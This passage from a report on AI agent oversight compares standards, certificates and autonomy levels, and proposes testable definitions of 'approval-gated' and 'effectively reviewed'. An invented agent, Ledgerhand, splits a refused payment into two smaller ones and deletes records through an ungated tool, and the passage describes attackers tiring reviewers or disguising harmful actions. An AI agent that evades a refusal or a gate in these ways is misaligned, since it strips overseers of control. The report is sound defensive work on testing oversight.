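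These regulators had influence because Tesla needed something from them before it could sell. Large customers have similar influence over software vendors because they can refuse to sign until a vendor's wording is specific, and they could change that wording much faster than a court.

### Supervising a car and approving an action

Tesla names such as "Full Self-Driving" exaggerate what the machine does, while "human-in-the-loop" can exaggerate what the person does. The effect may be similar, because a company relaxes when an employee seems to be in charge, much as a driver relaxes when the car seems to be.

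The California judge in the "Autopilot" case asked what an ordinary buyer would believe, so a vendor may not be able to defend an ambiguous phrase by its technical history. Tesla could point to aircraft, where "autopilot" has long meant a system that a pilot supervises, and a software vendor could point to machine learning, where a person who labels data is in the loop. But the ruling is one state's decision about cars and doesn't bind a court hearing a software case, and a professional buyer may be expected to know more than a motorist.

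A Level 2 car keeps moving when its driver looks away, whereas an approval gate holds an action until the manager approves it, so an absent manager does no harm. In Baum and Laux's terms, the driver is on the loop and the manager is in the loop. The gate loses this advantage over the car if the manager clicks "approve" without reading.

Adding "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving" made it more accurate but couldn't ensure that drivers supervised the car. Many cars with Level 2 features therefore use a camera or a steering-wheel sensor to monitor the driver, and sound a warning if the driver seems inattentive. Approval software has less evidence of attention, since a person can spend time on a prompt without reading it.

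## Standards, certificates and autonomy levels for AI agents

The label "organic" became informative once it had a written standard, inspectors and certificates. AI agents now have some of each, from standards bodies, governments and private companies. Suppose the vendor of the agent that tries to delete 4,000 customer accounts offers a buyer one of these documents as reassurance. The document would be useful if it required the agent to wait for a person's approval before the deletion, and if an agent that didn't wait would fail the assessment.

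### Formal standards for human oversight

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been preparing a document numbered 42105. DIN's *Information technology* (2025), a catalogue entry from the German standards institute, gives the document's title as "Guidance for human oversight of AI systems" and its comment deadline as 16 February 2026. ISO guidance consists of recommendations, so a product can't fail it. A vendor that claimed to follow 42105 would be claiming only that it had followed recommendations, although other standards could adopt the document's terms.

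The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a firmer standard, EN 18229-3, to support the oversight duty in *Article 14* of the EU AI Act. BSI, the British standards body, says on its page about the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, that the standard will provide "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance". The requirements make it firmer because a system can fail them. Harmonised standards translate legal duties into technical specifications, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Once the EU has formally listed such a standard, a provider that follows it can presume that its system complies with the part of the law the standard covers.

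By August 2026, the oversight standard had become a separate Part 3 of its series, although oversight had earlier been planned for Part 1. In December 2025, AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), interim advice from Spain's AI supervisory agency, listed oversight, logging and transparency as the three subjects of Part 1. In February 2026, VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association, also gave Part 1 as the expected place for oversight.

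The schedule has also been tight. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set a target of the last quarter of 2026 and allowed drafts to skip the usual final vote if public comments were favourable. Comments on the oversight draft closed on 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which left twelve weeks to settle any objections and publish by the end of the year.

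The draft costs from €105.20, but DIN publishes its table of contents for free. It lists three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In the database example, a manager might read the log the next morning, get an alert about an unusually large deletion, or watch the agent work. None of these headings describes holding a deletion until the manager answers. The clauses beneath them may allow for that, but the headings suit systems whose output a person can correct afterwards. Later headings cover the power to disregard, override or reverse an output, but a manager can't reverse a deletion that also removed the backups.

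The part on remote biometric identification, the use covered by the AI Act's two-person rule, does include a gate, under the heading "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs".

Two other headings could be valuable to buyers. One covers the time a person has to react, which is a real constraint, as PocketOS's nine-second deletion shows. The other is "Testing for automation bias". If the final clause requires a measured result, providers will have to test how often people accept a wrong output, much as Anthropic did with its planted commands. However, providers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so the company running the test will usually have an interest in a good result. For vendors of ordinary coding or email agents, the standard would be voluntary.

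In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still gathering views in early 2026, when its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked companies about the security of AI agents. Microsoft replied that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person. Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, both sell products that use approval prompts, and both named approval fatigue, in which people stop reading those prompts, as a core vulnerability. These replies may shape a later standard, but the consultation itself sets no requirements for vendors.

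### A certified company and a certified agent

ISO/IEC 42001 is the best-known AI standard that a company can already get a certificate for. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026), a catalogue entry for the version adopted in Europe this year, describes it as being for organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and regular reviews that an organisation uses to handle its AI risks. An outside auditor checks whether the organisation meets these requirements and can refuse the certificate.

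The certificate therefore describes the company and places few limits on how its product works. One vendor could pass by requiring approval before every deletion, and another could pass after deciding that its customers' backups make approval unnecessary, provided it records its reasons and reviews the decision once a year. A buyer can learn more by asking for the "statement of applicability", in which the company lists the controls it has adopted and justifies leaving others out.

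AIUC-1 comes closer to what a buyer of agents wants, because it certifies particular agent systems. It is a private scheme from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also works on insurance for agents. An insurer that must pay for accidents has some reason to want strict tests.

One of its controls deals with human review. myctrl.tools' *Flag high risk outputs* reproduces a version of it from before the mid-2026 revisions. In that version, the control is optional. A vendor that adopts it must define which outputs count as high-risk and set up a way to detect them, and can prove this with a policy document and a screenshot of the detection rule. A documented process for who reviews the flagged outputs, and how quickly, is only "supplemental" evidence.

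A vendor could probably satisfy that version without holding anything back, because the customer may already have received an output that is flagged for review. The control also concerns what an agent tells people, such as medical or financial advice, more than what it does to a database. AIUC-1 covers tool calls in a separate control, so a buyer worried about deletions should ask for the evidence on that one.

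The buyer should also ask which version of AIUC-1 the auditor used. A second copy of the controls, from the AI testing company LatticeFlow AI, gives the flagging control a different number and uses somewhat stronger wording, calling for "timely human review and intervention".

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes an assessment process in which AIUC runs technical tests before an independent audit. The process begins with deciding which agents to assess, usually the riskiest. A vendor with five agents could therefore hold a certificate that covers only one of them, and its salespeople might not tell buyers which one.

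In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, AIUC itself argued that a high-risk use of AI needs a conclusion specific to that deployment, updated periodically. That is sound advice, and it limits what any product certificate can establish, since the customer chooses the approver and may later turn approvals off.

Small buyers have the most to gain from a good certificate. *Setting the standard for agentic development* (2026), by the coding platform Lovable and AIUC, describes teams without developers building live applications by typing what they want. Both companies have something to sell, but such teams seem unlikely to test an approval gate themselves by connecting a dummy server.

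### Singapore's guidance on where to put a checkpoint

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has published a governance framework specifically for agents. Under the framework, organisations should "define significant checkpoints or action boundaries that require human approval". The four triggers for approval are high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits set by the user.

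Deleting 4,000 accounts and sending an email would each meet at least one of the triggers. But each organisation decides what counts as high-stakes, the framework is voluntary, and nobody inspects the result. A buyer may find the framework most useful as a checklist for writing a contract.

The consensus report that followed an international meeting of AI safety scientists in Singapore in May 2026 includes a principle on human oversight. It calls for structured human decisions at defined points, with more control over actions that are risky, sensitive or hard to reverse. Accepted methods include approval before an action, live monitoring, review in batches, and oversight with help from AI. This flexibility makes sense as advice, since no single method suits every task, but a vendor whose staff review actions once a week, after they have happened, could say that it follows the principle.

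The same report describes how companies' controls go beyond yes-or-no approval. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asked for confirmation before consequential actions, required the user to keep watching on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for confirmation or hand control back so the user can change the details. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, offers "approve", "edit" and "reject".

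If the manager edits an action during approval, for example by narrowing the filter from 4,000 accounts to 12, the action that runs should match the edited version, and a test of binding has to check this too. The report also cites researchers at Google DeepMind who expect attackers to deliberately wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. A gate that passed a test with honest prompts might fail against such attacks.

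It recommends "graduated autonomy", in which an agent that proves reliable needs fewer approvals. This is a sensible way to save people's attention, and a buyer who counted 51 prompts in January might count five in June. A vendor that works this way should say who relaxes the approval requirement and how customers will find out.

### A specification that a gateway can fail

Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification for software that checks calls to MCP servers, shows that the rules for a gate can be exact. It lists 22 requirements for a conforming gateway and 13 areas that its tests must cover, including approval of sensitive tools.

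When the agent proposes the deletion, the gateway checks whether the delete tool is on a list of forbidden tools. It then checks the list of allowed tools, if the administrator has made one, and the list of "sensitive" tools. For a sensitive tool, the gateway must call an approval function and pass it the agent's identity, the tool's name and the call's inputs. The function returns "approved", "denied" or "pending", and the call continues only if the answer is "approved". If nobody has set up an approval function, or if something goes wrong, the gateway must refuse the call. It must also record every decision.

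These rules settle several points that MCP leaves open, and a tester could check each one in an afternoon. For example, a "pending" status blocks the call, so silence does not count as consent.

However, the list of sensitive tools is empty by default, so a new, fully conforming gateway may require no approvals. The list identifies tools by name, so an administrator has to remember to add the general query tool as well as the delete tool.

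Neither the rules for the approval function nor the list of conformance requirements requires a person to answer. The gateway would still conform if a developer wrote a function that always returned "approved" or passed the question to an automated reviewer. Microsoft has specified an approval gate with some care, but the specification would need a separate rule to require that a human give the approval.

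| Document | What it covers | Can a product fail it? | Who checks | What a buyer can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42105, draft | Guidance on human oversight | No | Nobody | Title free, text for sale |
| EN 18229-3, draft | Requirements for oversight of AI systems | Yes | Usually the provider | Contents list free, text for sale |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management of AI | No, only the company can | An outside auditor | The certificate and its scope |
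| AIUC-1, flagging control | Detection of risky outputs | Yes, if the vendor includes it | AIUC and an independent auditor | Public copies of the controls |
| Singapore's agent framework | When to require human approval | No | Nobody | The full text |
| Microsoft's gateway, draft | How a gate handles sensitive tools | Yes | Whoever builds the gateway | The full text |

A buyer could combine them, using Singapore's triggers to help decide which actions need approval, Microsoft's rules to see how the software should hold those actions, and an outside auditor like those used for AIUC-1 to test the result. But a vendor's display of any one of these names doesn't show that a person must approve the deletion.

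### Grading the user's role

A strict definition of a single term sorts products into those that meet it and those that don't. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead proposes a scale of five levels, each named after the user's role. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, so a developer can give a very capable agent little freedom.

| Level | User's role | How they share the work | With 51 customer emails |
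|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work and the agent helps on request | The user writes each email and asks for better wording |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and act, and the user can take over | They draft the emails together and the user sends some |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | The agent asks what tone to use and which customers to leave out |
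| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and turns to the user when it is stuck or needs permission | The agent writes everything and asks before sending |
| 5 | Observer | The user watches and can stop the agent | The emails go out while the user reads the log |

A level on this scale is more informative to a buyer than "human-in-the-loop", which could describe any of the first four levels and, in loose usage, the fifth. Approval is at Level 4, one step from the top, where the user has handed over nearly everything except permission, although vendors advertise "approval-gated" as a sign of tight control. Somebody who wants to shape the emails would be better served by an agent at Level 2 or 3.

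Levels are also easier to agree on when products differ greatly. A research assistant that asks ten questions about a user's needs but never requests permission is hard to classify with a yes-or-no test for approval, but Level 3 describes it well.

A user can pass through most of the scale in ten minutes. Suppose a salesperson rewrites the agent's first draft (Level 2), answers its question about tone (Level 3), and approves the first email with the option "allow for this session" (Level 4). The agent then sends the other 50 emails without asking for approval (Level 5). The vendor could truthfully advertise any of these levels, and would probably choose the one the customer prefers.

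Staufer and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they applied the five levels to real products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent agents. Business agents were typically at Level 1 or 2 while a customer was setting them up, and at Levels 3 to 5 once they were running. A product's level can also depend on its user's habits. Anthropic's research on how people use its agents found that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than beginners do, though they also interrupt the agent more often.

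A vendor could instead give a level for each kind of action, such as Level 3 for drafting emails and Level 4 for sending them, which is much more informative. A scale can spare people from arguing over which products deserve a label, but Level 4 still needs a definition. Someone has to decide whether a user who approves a whole session once is still an "approver" of the 50th email, and a strict definition of "approval-gated" would have to answer the same question.

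Like SAE's driving levels, the scale describes an assigned role and says little about how well anyone performs it.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and his co-authors would attach the levels to certificates. An independent body would examine evidence from the developer and state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical design and the environment it works in. Setting a maximum is helpful because it applies however often a user moves between lower levels. If the certifier counted a session-long approval as Level 5, an agent with a Level 4 certificate would breach its limit by sending the other 50 emails without asking.

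They suggest choosing the limit by running the agent on a set of tasks with different amounts of human help and finding the least help with which it does well enough. Suppose the pass mark is 95 out of 100 tasks, and an agent handles 90 correctly by itself but proposes something harmful in the other ten. It fails at Level 5. With an approver who stops nine of the ten harmful actions, 99 tasks end without harm, so the agent passes at Level 4.

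That result depends on who acts as the approver. If the person catches only 13.6% of the harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, the score is about 91 and the agent fails at Level 4 as well. A certifier that used fresh, attentive experts would approve agents that are unsafe with ordinary staff. The certifier would have to publish how it chose the reviewers, how many prompts they answered and how many harmful actions they caught.

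Certificates would also go out of date quickly. A vendor can replace the model inside an agent overnight, connect the agent to a new tool or change which actions need permission, and any of these changes could make the old test irrelevant. A certifier could require a new test after each important change, which would be expensive for small vendors, or accept small changes without one, which would require rules about what counts as small. AIUC-1 and all other software certificates have this problem, but it is worse for a certificate meant mainly to show how far people can trust an agent to work alone.

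For now, buyers would struggle to make such a judgement themselves. Staufer and colleagues found no published internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents they studied, and no information about outside testing for 23. These figures concern safety in general, and some vendors that publish no test results do explain their approval settings in detail.

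## A testable definition of "approval-gated", worked through

Buyers could judge agents more easily if "approval-gated" had a definition that outsiders could test. The definition below is original to this report, and no vendor or standards body has adopted it. It starts from two published accounts, one of what a person needs to oversee an AI system and one of how software can involve that person.

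### What the reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions for effective oversight, by which they mean oversight that reduces risk. Suppose an employee in an accounts department approves payments that an agent proposes. The employee needs:

- Causal power, which is the ability to make a relevant difference. A "reject" button that stops the payment provides it. A broken button is only a "pseudo-option".
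- Epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would avert it. The employee doesn't have to know everything, but may have to know the supplier's usual bank account.
- Self-control, which is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job that may be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
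- Fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk. An employee who approves everything in order to go home early doesn't have them.

On this account, the first three conditions also make the employee morally responsible for the outcome. If the "reject" button does nothing, the employee isn't responsible for a bad payment, even if the log records an approval. People seem to feel this difference. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

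Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" vague because an admissions tool and a factory robot need different kinds of control. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't say how much is enough. That makes sense for a general theory, but a buyer comparing two products needs a way to measure how effective the control is.

### What the software asks

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use computability theory, the mathematics of what machines can compute, to model a human-in-the-loop system as a program that sometimes pauses for a person to answer a question. A question is a "real query" if the answer can change which results the program may still produce. Being able to stop the program doesn't count. This gives three kinds of set-up, which they illustrate with a route planner.

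| Set-up | Real queries | Route planner | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Offers one route to accept or reject | Proposes one payment to approve or reject |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | Offers several routes to choose from | Offers three payment schedules to choose from |
| Involved interaction | Several, with no fixed limit | Asks about the trip as it plans, and may suggest the train | Asks about cash, priorities and disputed bills as it plans |

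An approval gate that offers only "approve" and "reject" is therefore trivial monitoring, however well it works. Chiodo and colleagues recommend more involvement where possible, partly because a person learns something from each real query about how the program is reaching its result. But they accept that a person who can only stop the program still has a crucial safety role. They also point out that a long exchange between person and program makes it harder to tell whose contribution caused a bad result.

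Trivial monitoring covers both a gate that waits for approval and a system that continues unless someone objects. Baum and Laux's test separates the two, and the difference can be fatal. Chiodo and colleagues describe the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car kept driving by default and first warned its human driver of the collision 0.2 seconds before impact.

Chiodo and colleagues also warn that outsiders will struggle to tell which kind of set-up a system has, since software can prompt a person many times and ignore the answers. A gate is easier to check because a tester can refuse an action and see whether it happens anyway.

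### Two claims instead of one

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of testing oversight. An auditor can go through a checklist, which takes few resources, but may approve oversight that doesn't work. Or researchers can run an experiment to see whether people catch errors, which is more informative but takes more resources, and the result may not apply elsewhere. Langer et al. suggest combining the two, and warn that without testable standards, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant".

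A seller could make a separate claim for each kind of test. "Approval-gated" would describe the software and could be tested with a checklist, while "effectively reviewed" would describe how well people use it and would need an experiment.

A product is approval-gated for a published list of actions if it meets five conditions:

1. Every listed action waits until a person approves it, whichever tool the agent uses.
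2. If the person refuses, the action doesn't happen by another route.
3. Silence counts as refusal, and so does an error.
4. The action that runs has exactly the effect that the person approved.
5. The seller discloses every standing approval, including who can grant it, which later actions it covers and how long it lasts. Later actions within those limits don't have to wait again.

The listed actions are effectively reviewed at a stated rate, such as 90%, if a test with planted requests shows with 95% confidence that reviewers under their normal workload catch at least that share of bad requests. The result must also include the number of legitimate requests they refused.

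A seller could still choose a very short list, so the term should always appear with its list, as in "approval-gated for payments and deletions". Buyers can then see which actions are left out. A seller whose gate accepts answers from an automated reviewer would need another term, such as "automatically reviewed", though planted requests could test that reviewer too.

### An invented product takes the gate test

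Suppose a company sells Ledgerhand, an agent for accounts departments. Its website describes the product as approval-gated for payments of €5,000 or more, changes to suppliers' bank details, and deletions. The manual mentions an option to trust a supplier for 30 days. A tester connects Ledgerhand to a dummy bank and a dummy accounting database, which record every message but move no money.

| Condition | Test | Result |
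|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Request each listed action through every tool, with nobody at the screen | Fail: the general query tool deletes a record without a prompt |
| Refusal | Refuse an €8,000 payment, then let the agent continue | Fail: the agent pays the bill in two parts of €4,000 |
| Silence | Leave a request overnight, close the window, disconnect the network | Pass: nothing runs |
| Binding | Approve a payment, then change the supplier's bank account before the money goes out | Fail: the money goes to the new account |
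| Disclosure | Choose every approval option and count the later actions that run without a prompt | Fail: "trust this supplier" covers payments of any size, which the manual doesn't mention |

The vendor can fix the first failure by giving the query tool a read-only database login. It can fix the second by making the gate add up payments towards the same bill. The last needs only an extra sentence in the manual, unless the vendor decides to limit payments.

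Ledgerhand already handles unanswered approval requests correctly. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, has a similar rule. An action that needs approval must not run until a decision arrives, and the specification recommends denying the action if none arrives in time.

The binding failure is the hardest to notice. Somebody has changed the supplier's bank account number in the database, but the agent's call is still "pay €8,000 to supplier 212", so a digital fingerprint of the call would still match. Ledgerhand needs to include the account number in what the employee approves and check it again just before paying. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes tying an approval to the current state of the task in this way. In its example, somebody approves an invoice and the supplier is then blocked, so the old approval no longer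 authorises the payment.

In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) audited ten products for running agents. They could measure binding in eight of them, and in four of those eight, what ran could change after approval.

After the repairs, Ledgerhand passes all five tests and can be called "approval-gated". It should be tested again whenever the vendor adds a tool or changes the gate.

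Any such definition may lead sellers to design their software to pass the test. For the gate, this is mostly good, because a vendor that rewrites its software until a refusal always stops a payment has given buyers the control that "approval-gated" implies. But a vendor might fix only the tools and requests it expects the tester to try, so the tester has to vary them.

The five conditions also avoid the objection that a definition will freeze a young technology, because they don't mention prompts, buttons or protocols. MCP's designers had good reason not to prescribe a prompt that might become outdated, and these conditions don't prescribe one either. A manager could approve 51 emails on one page, or approve a payment by phone, as long as the software held each action for approval and carried out only what the manager had approved.

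The objection is stronger against the list of actions. An agent that writes and runs its own programs may cause harm in a way that nobody thought to list, and its seller may have to gate whole programs rather than individual actions. The list therefore needs regular revision, and an EU aviation security rule offers a model. The rule, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, recommends reviewing the technical requirements for planted X-ray images at least every two years.

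### Planting bad requests

Airports and medical laboratories have long tested people in this way. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds. Clinical laboratories have to analyse samples whose contents only the test organiser knows. The report proposes similar tests for the employees who review what AI companies' own agents do. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of these reviewers, although outside researchers have tested the automated monitors that pass cases on to them.

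Ledgerhand's first customer could plant a duplicate invoice, a payment ten times larger than the purchase order, or a payment to a bank account that somebody changed the day before. Each would look like any other request and arrive at an ordinary time, including late in the day. The software would discard the planted request even if the employee approved it.

Somebody has to establish that each planted request is bad. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that testers who invent a case know the answer by design. For cases from past work, it recommends having people evaluate them with enough time and resources, then comparing the results with what reviewers catch under their usual load.

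The test doesn't measure Sterz and colleagues' conditions separately. An employee who misses a duplicate invoice gets the same score whether the cause was ignorance, boredom or indifference, so a manager who wants to improve the score has to find out which it was. The test is also weak against dishonest employees, who can refuse a planted request if they recognise it and later approve a real fraud. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) likewise accepts that designers may be unable to prevent poor oversight by people with bad intentions.

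### Why 29 requests, and why all of them

Suppose a team catches exactly 90% of bad requests. The chance that it catches 29 planted requests in a row is

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

A team with a 90% catch rate has just under a 5% chance of catching all 29, and a worse team has a lower chance. A team that catches all 29 has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that its catch rate is at least 90%. Catching 28 in a row is not quite enough, because a team with a 90% catch rate has about a 5.2% chance of doing so. Showing a catch rate of at least 95% with the same confidence requires catching 59 in a row.

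A test that allows no misses can fail good reviewers. A team that catches 99% of bad requests would still miss at least one of 29 about a quarter of the time. A longer test can allow a few misses and give the same confidence.

| Catch rate to show | Planted requests, no misses | One miss allowed | Two misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |

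The 99% team would pass the 61-request test about 98% of the time. The tester has to choose the test's length beforehand, because a team that could keep adding requests until it passed would have an unfair advantage.

Suppose Ledgerhand's customer plants 29 requests and its team catches 24, or 83%. That is far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, but with so few requests, the customer can claim with 95% confidence only that the team catches at least about 67%. The manager redesigns the prompt to show a supplier's old and new bank accounts side by side and gives the team fewer requests to review. In a second test, the team misses one of 61 planted requests and refuses 3% of the legitimate ones. The customer can now call its payments "effectively reviewed at 90%", alongside the date and the rate of mistaken refusals.

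These numbers are much larger than those in laboratory testing. According to the State of Oregon, most laboratory test sets contain five samples and arrive three times a year. US federal regulations (eCFR) set the pass mark for fungal testing (mycology) at 80%. A reviewer who caught only half of all bad requests would catch at least four out of five, and so pass, about 19% of the time. Five planted requests might reveal a team that never reads anything, but they couldn't support a claim of a 90% catch rate.

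The calculation also assumes that each planted request is an independent trial with the same chance of being caught. But reviewers get tired, and some kinds of fraud are harder to spot than others. A tester should therefore spread the requests across the working day and report results for each kind of fraud. If ten people share the 29 requests, the test measures the team's average, and the team could pass even if one member approves everything.

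### Building to this test is easier

A customer or vendor could game the reviewer test more easily than the gate test, by planting only obvious frauds, using its best employee, or warning the team. It could also repeat the test and publish only the successes. A team that catches 90% of frauds passes the 29-request test about 5% of the time, but if it takes the test 20 times, it has a 62% chance of passing at least once.

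Laboratories face similar temptations, and their regulators have rules to keep them from giving in. The Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, says staff must test the samples the same way, and the same number of times, as patients' specimens. Under the mycology rules, a laboratory that fails to take part scores zero unless it has an accepted excuse. In a test of approval, an outsider could write the planted requests, the usual staff could answer them, and the company could register each test in advance and publish every result.

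These rules would only partly answer the objection. Pistillo and colleagues note that tests of this kind probably overstate how well people do in practice, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. A tester can reduce suspicion by making planted requests rare, but this makes the test longer. If one request in 100 is planted, a test with 29 planted requests takes 2,900 requests in total. Planting one in ten would reduce the total to 290, but could make the team unusually alert. The EU aviation rule calls for both a minimum and a maximum share of planted images.

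### How many reviewers a promise needs

A buyer can rule out some claims of careful review before running a test. Suppose Ledgerhand makes 1,000 tool calls an hour and a tenth of them need approval. At two minutes each, those 100 requests take 200 minutes to review, more than three people can manage in an hour even without breaks. If the agent runs day and night, the company needs 14 reviewers working 40-hour weeks.

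With one person on duty, each request gets 36 seconds. That may be enough to spot a wrong bank account in a good prompt, but not to compare an invoice with a contract. A buyer can calculate the time per request from the number of requests and staff, which the company should have in its records.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the company should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. It could also require approval for only 3% of calls, which would keep one person busy for the whole hour. The published list would then be shorter, and buyers could see which actions no longer wait for approval.

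### What a small company can afford

The gate test takes little work. One tester with a dummy server can check a product for all its customers, and a small vendor can run the same tests as a large one. The reviewer test takes more work, because somebody has to write realistic requests, plant them and interpret the results. Langer and colleagues note that this requires expertise in psychology or in how people use computers, and that small businesses often lack the resources even for ordinary compliance work.

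Small companies also have fewer real requests to hide planted ones among. A company that gets 100 approval requests an hour receives 2,900 in 29 hours, while one that gets 50 a week needs 58 weeks. By then, the vendor may have replaced the model and the customer may have replaced the reviewer.

The objection that testing favours large firms therefore still applies to "effectively reviewed" but not to "approval-gated". Several small customers could pool their tests, though the result would describe their average rather than any one office. A vendor could also pay for a pooled test, but it would then have a reason to choose careful customers. A small company that can do neither could still plant 14 requests and, if its staff caught them all, claim a catch rate of 80%.

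### Whose result it is

A second customer might use the same version of Ledgerhand and catch only half as many bad requests. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which analysed 695 incidents, found that how an organisation deploys an agent, not just the model, determines what users can know, see, stop and undo. Training and workload also differ between offices, so a catch rate measured in one is weak evidence of the rate in another.

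This objection is correct, which is why there are two claims. The vendor can advertise its gate, but only the customer whose staff took the test can claim "effectively reviewed". A vendor may still publish customers' results, provided it includes the bad ones and describes the conditions. If three teams caught 93%, 90% and 61%, a buyer would learn that good review is possible with the product but not guaranteed.

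Separating the claims also makes it harder to blame the wrong party. Chiodo and colleagues point out that after the Uber crash, criminal and civil liability fell on the employee in the car, despite allegations that the technology was flawed and the company's safety culture was poor. If Ledgerhand sends money to an account that nobody approved, the fault lies in the gate, and the reviewer's test score is irrelevant. If the prompt showed the wrong account clearly and the employee had time to read it, the reviewer may share the blame. Publishing results for teams rather than individuals would reduce the risk that managers use the tests mainly to find someone to punish.

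### A certificate can make people careless

Suppose a team receives 100 requests an hour over a working year of 2,000 hours. If one in 10,000 is harmful, the team will see 20 harmful requests. A team that catches 90% of them lets two through, and one that performs like Anthropic's testers lets through about 17. Even two fraudulent payments could ruin a small company.

The objection that certificates create false confidence still applies, because a buyer may see "effectively reviewed" and stop worrying. Printing the rate beside the words and adding an expiry date would help, but some buyers will ignore both. Reviewers may also relax: they could pass a test in January, see only harmless payments for months, and approve almost everything by June. Planting a few test requests every week would reveal this decline sooner than an annual test, and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed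 might slow it.

A catch rate also counts every miss equally. A team that passes with two misses out of 61 might have missed two duplicate invoices for €5,000, or two changes of bank details that would send every later payment to a thief. A company could require two people to approve changes of bank details, or deny the agent permission to make them.
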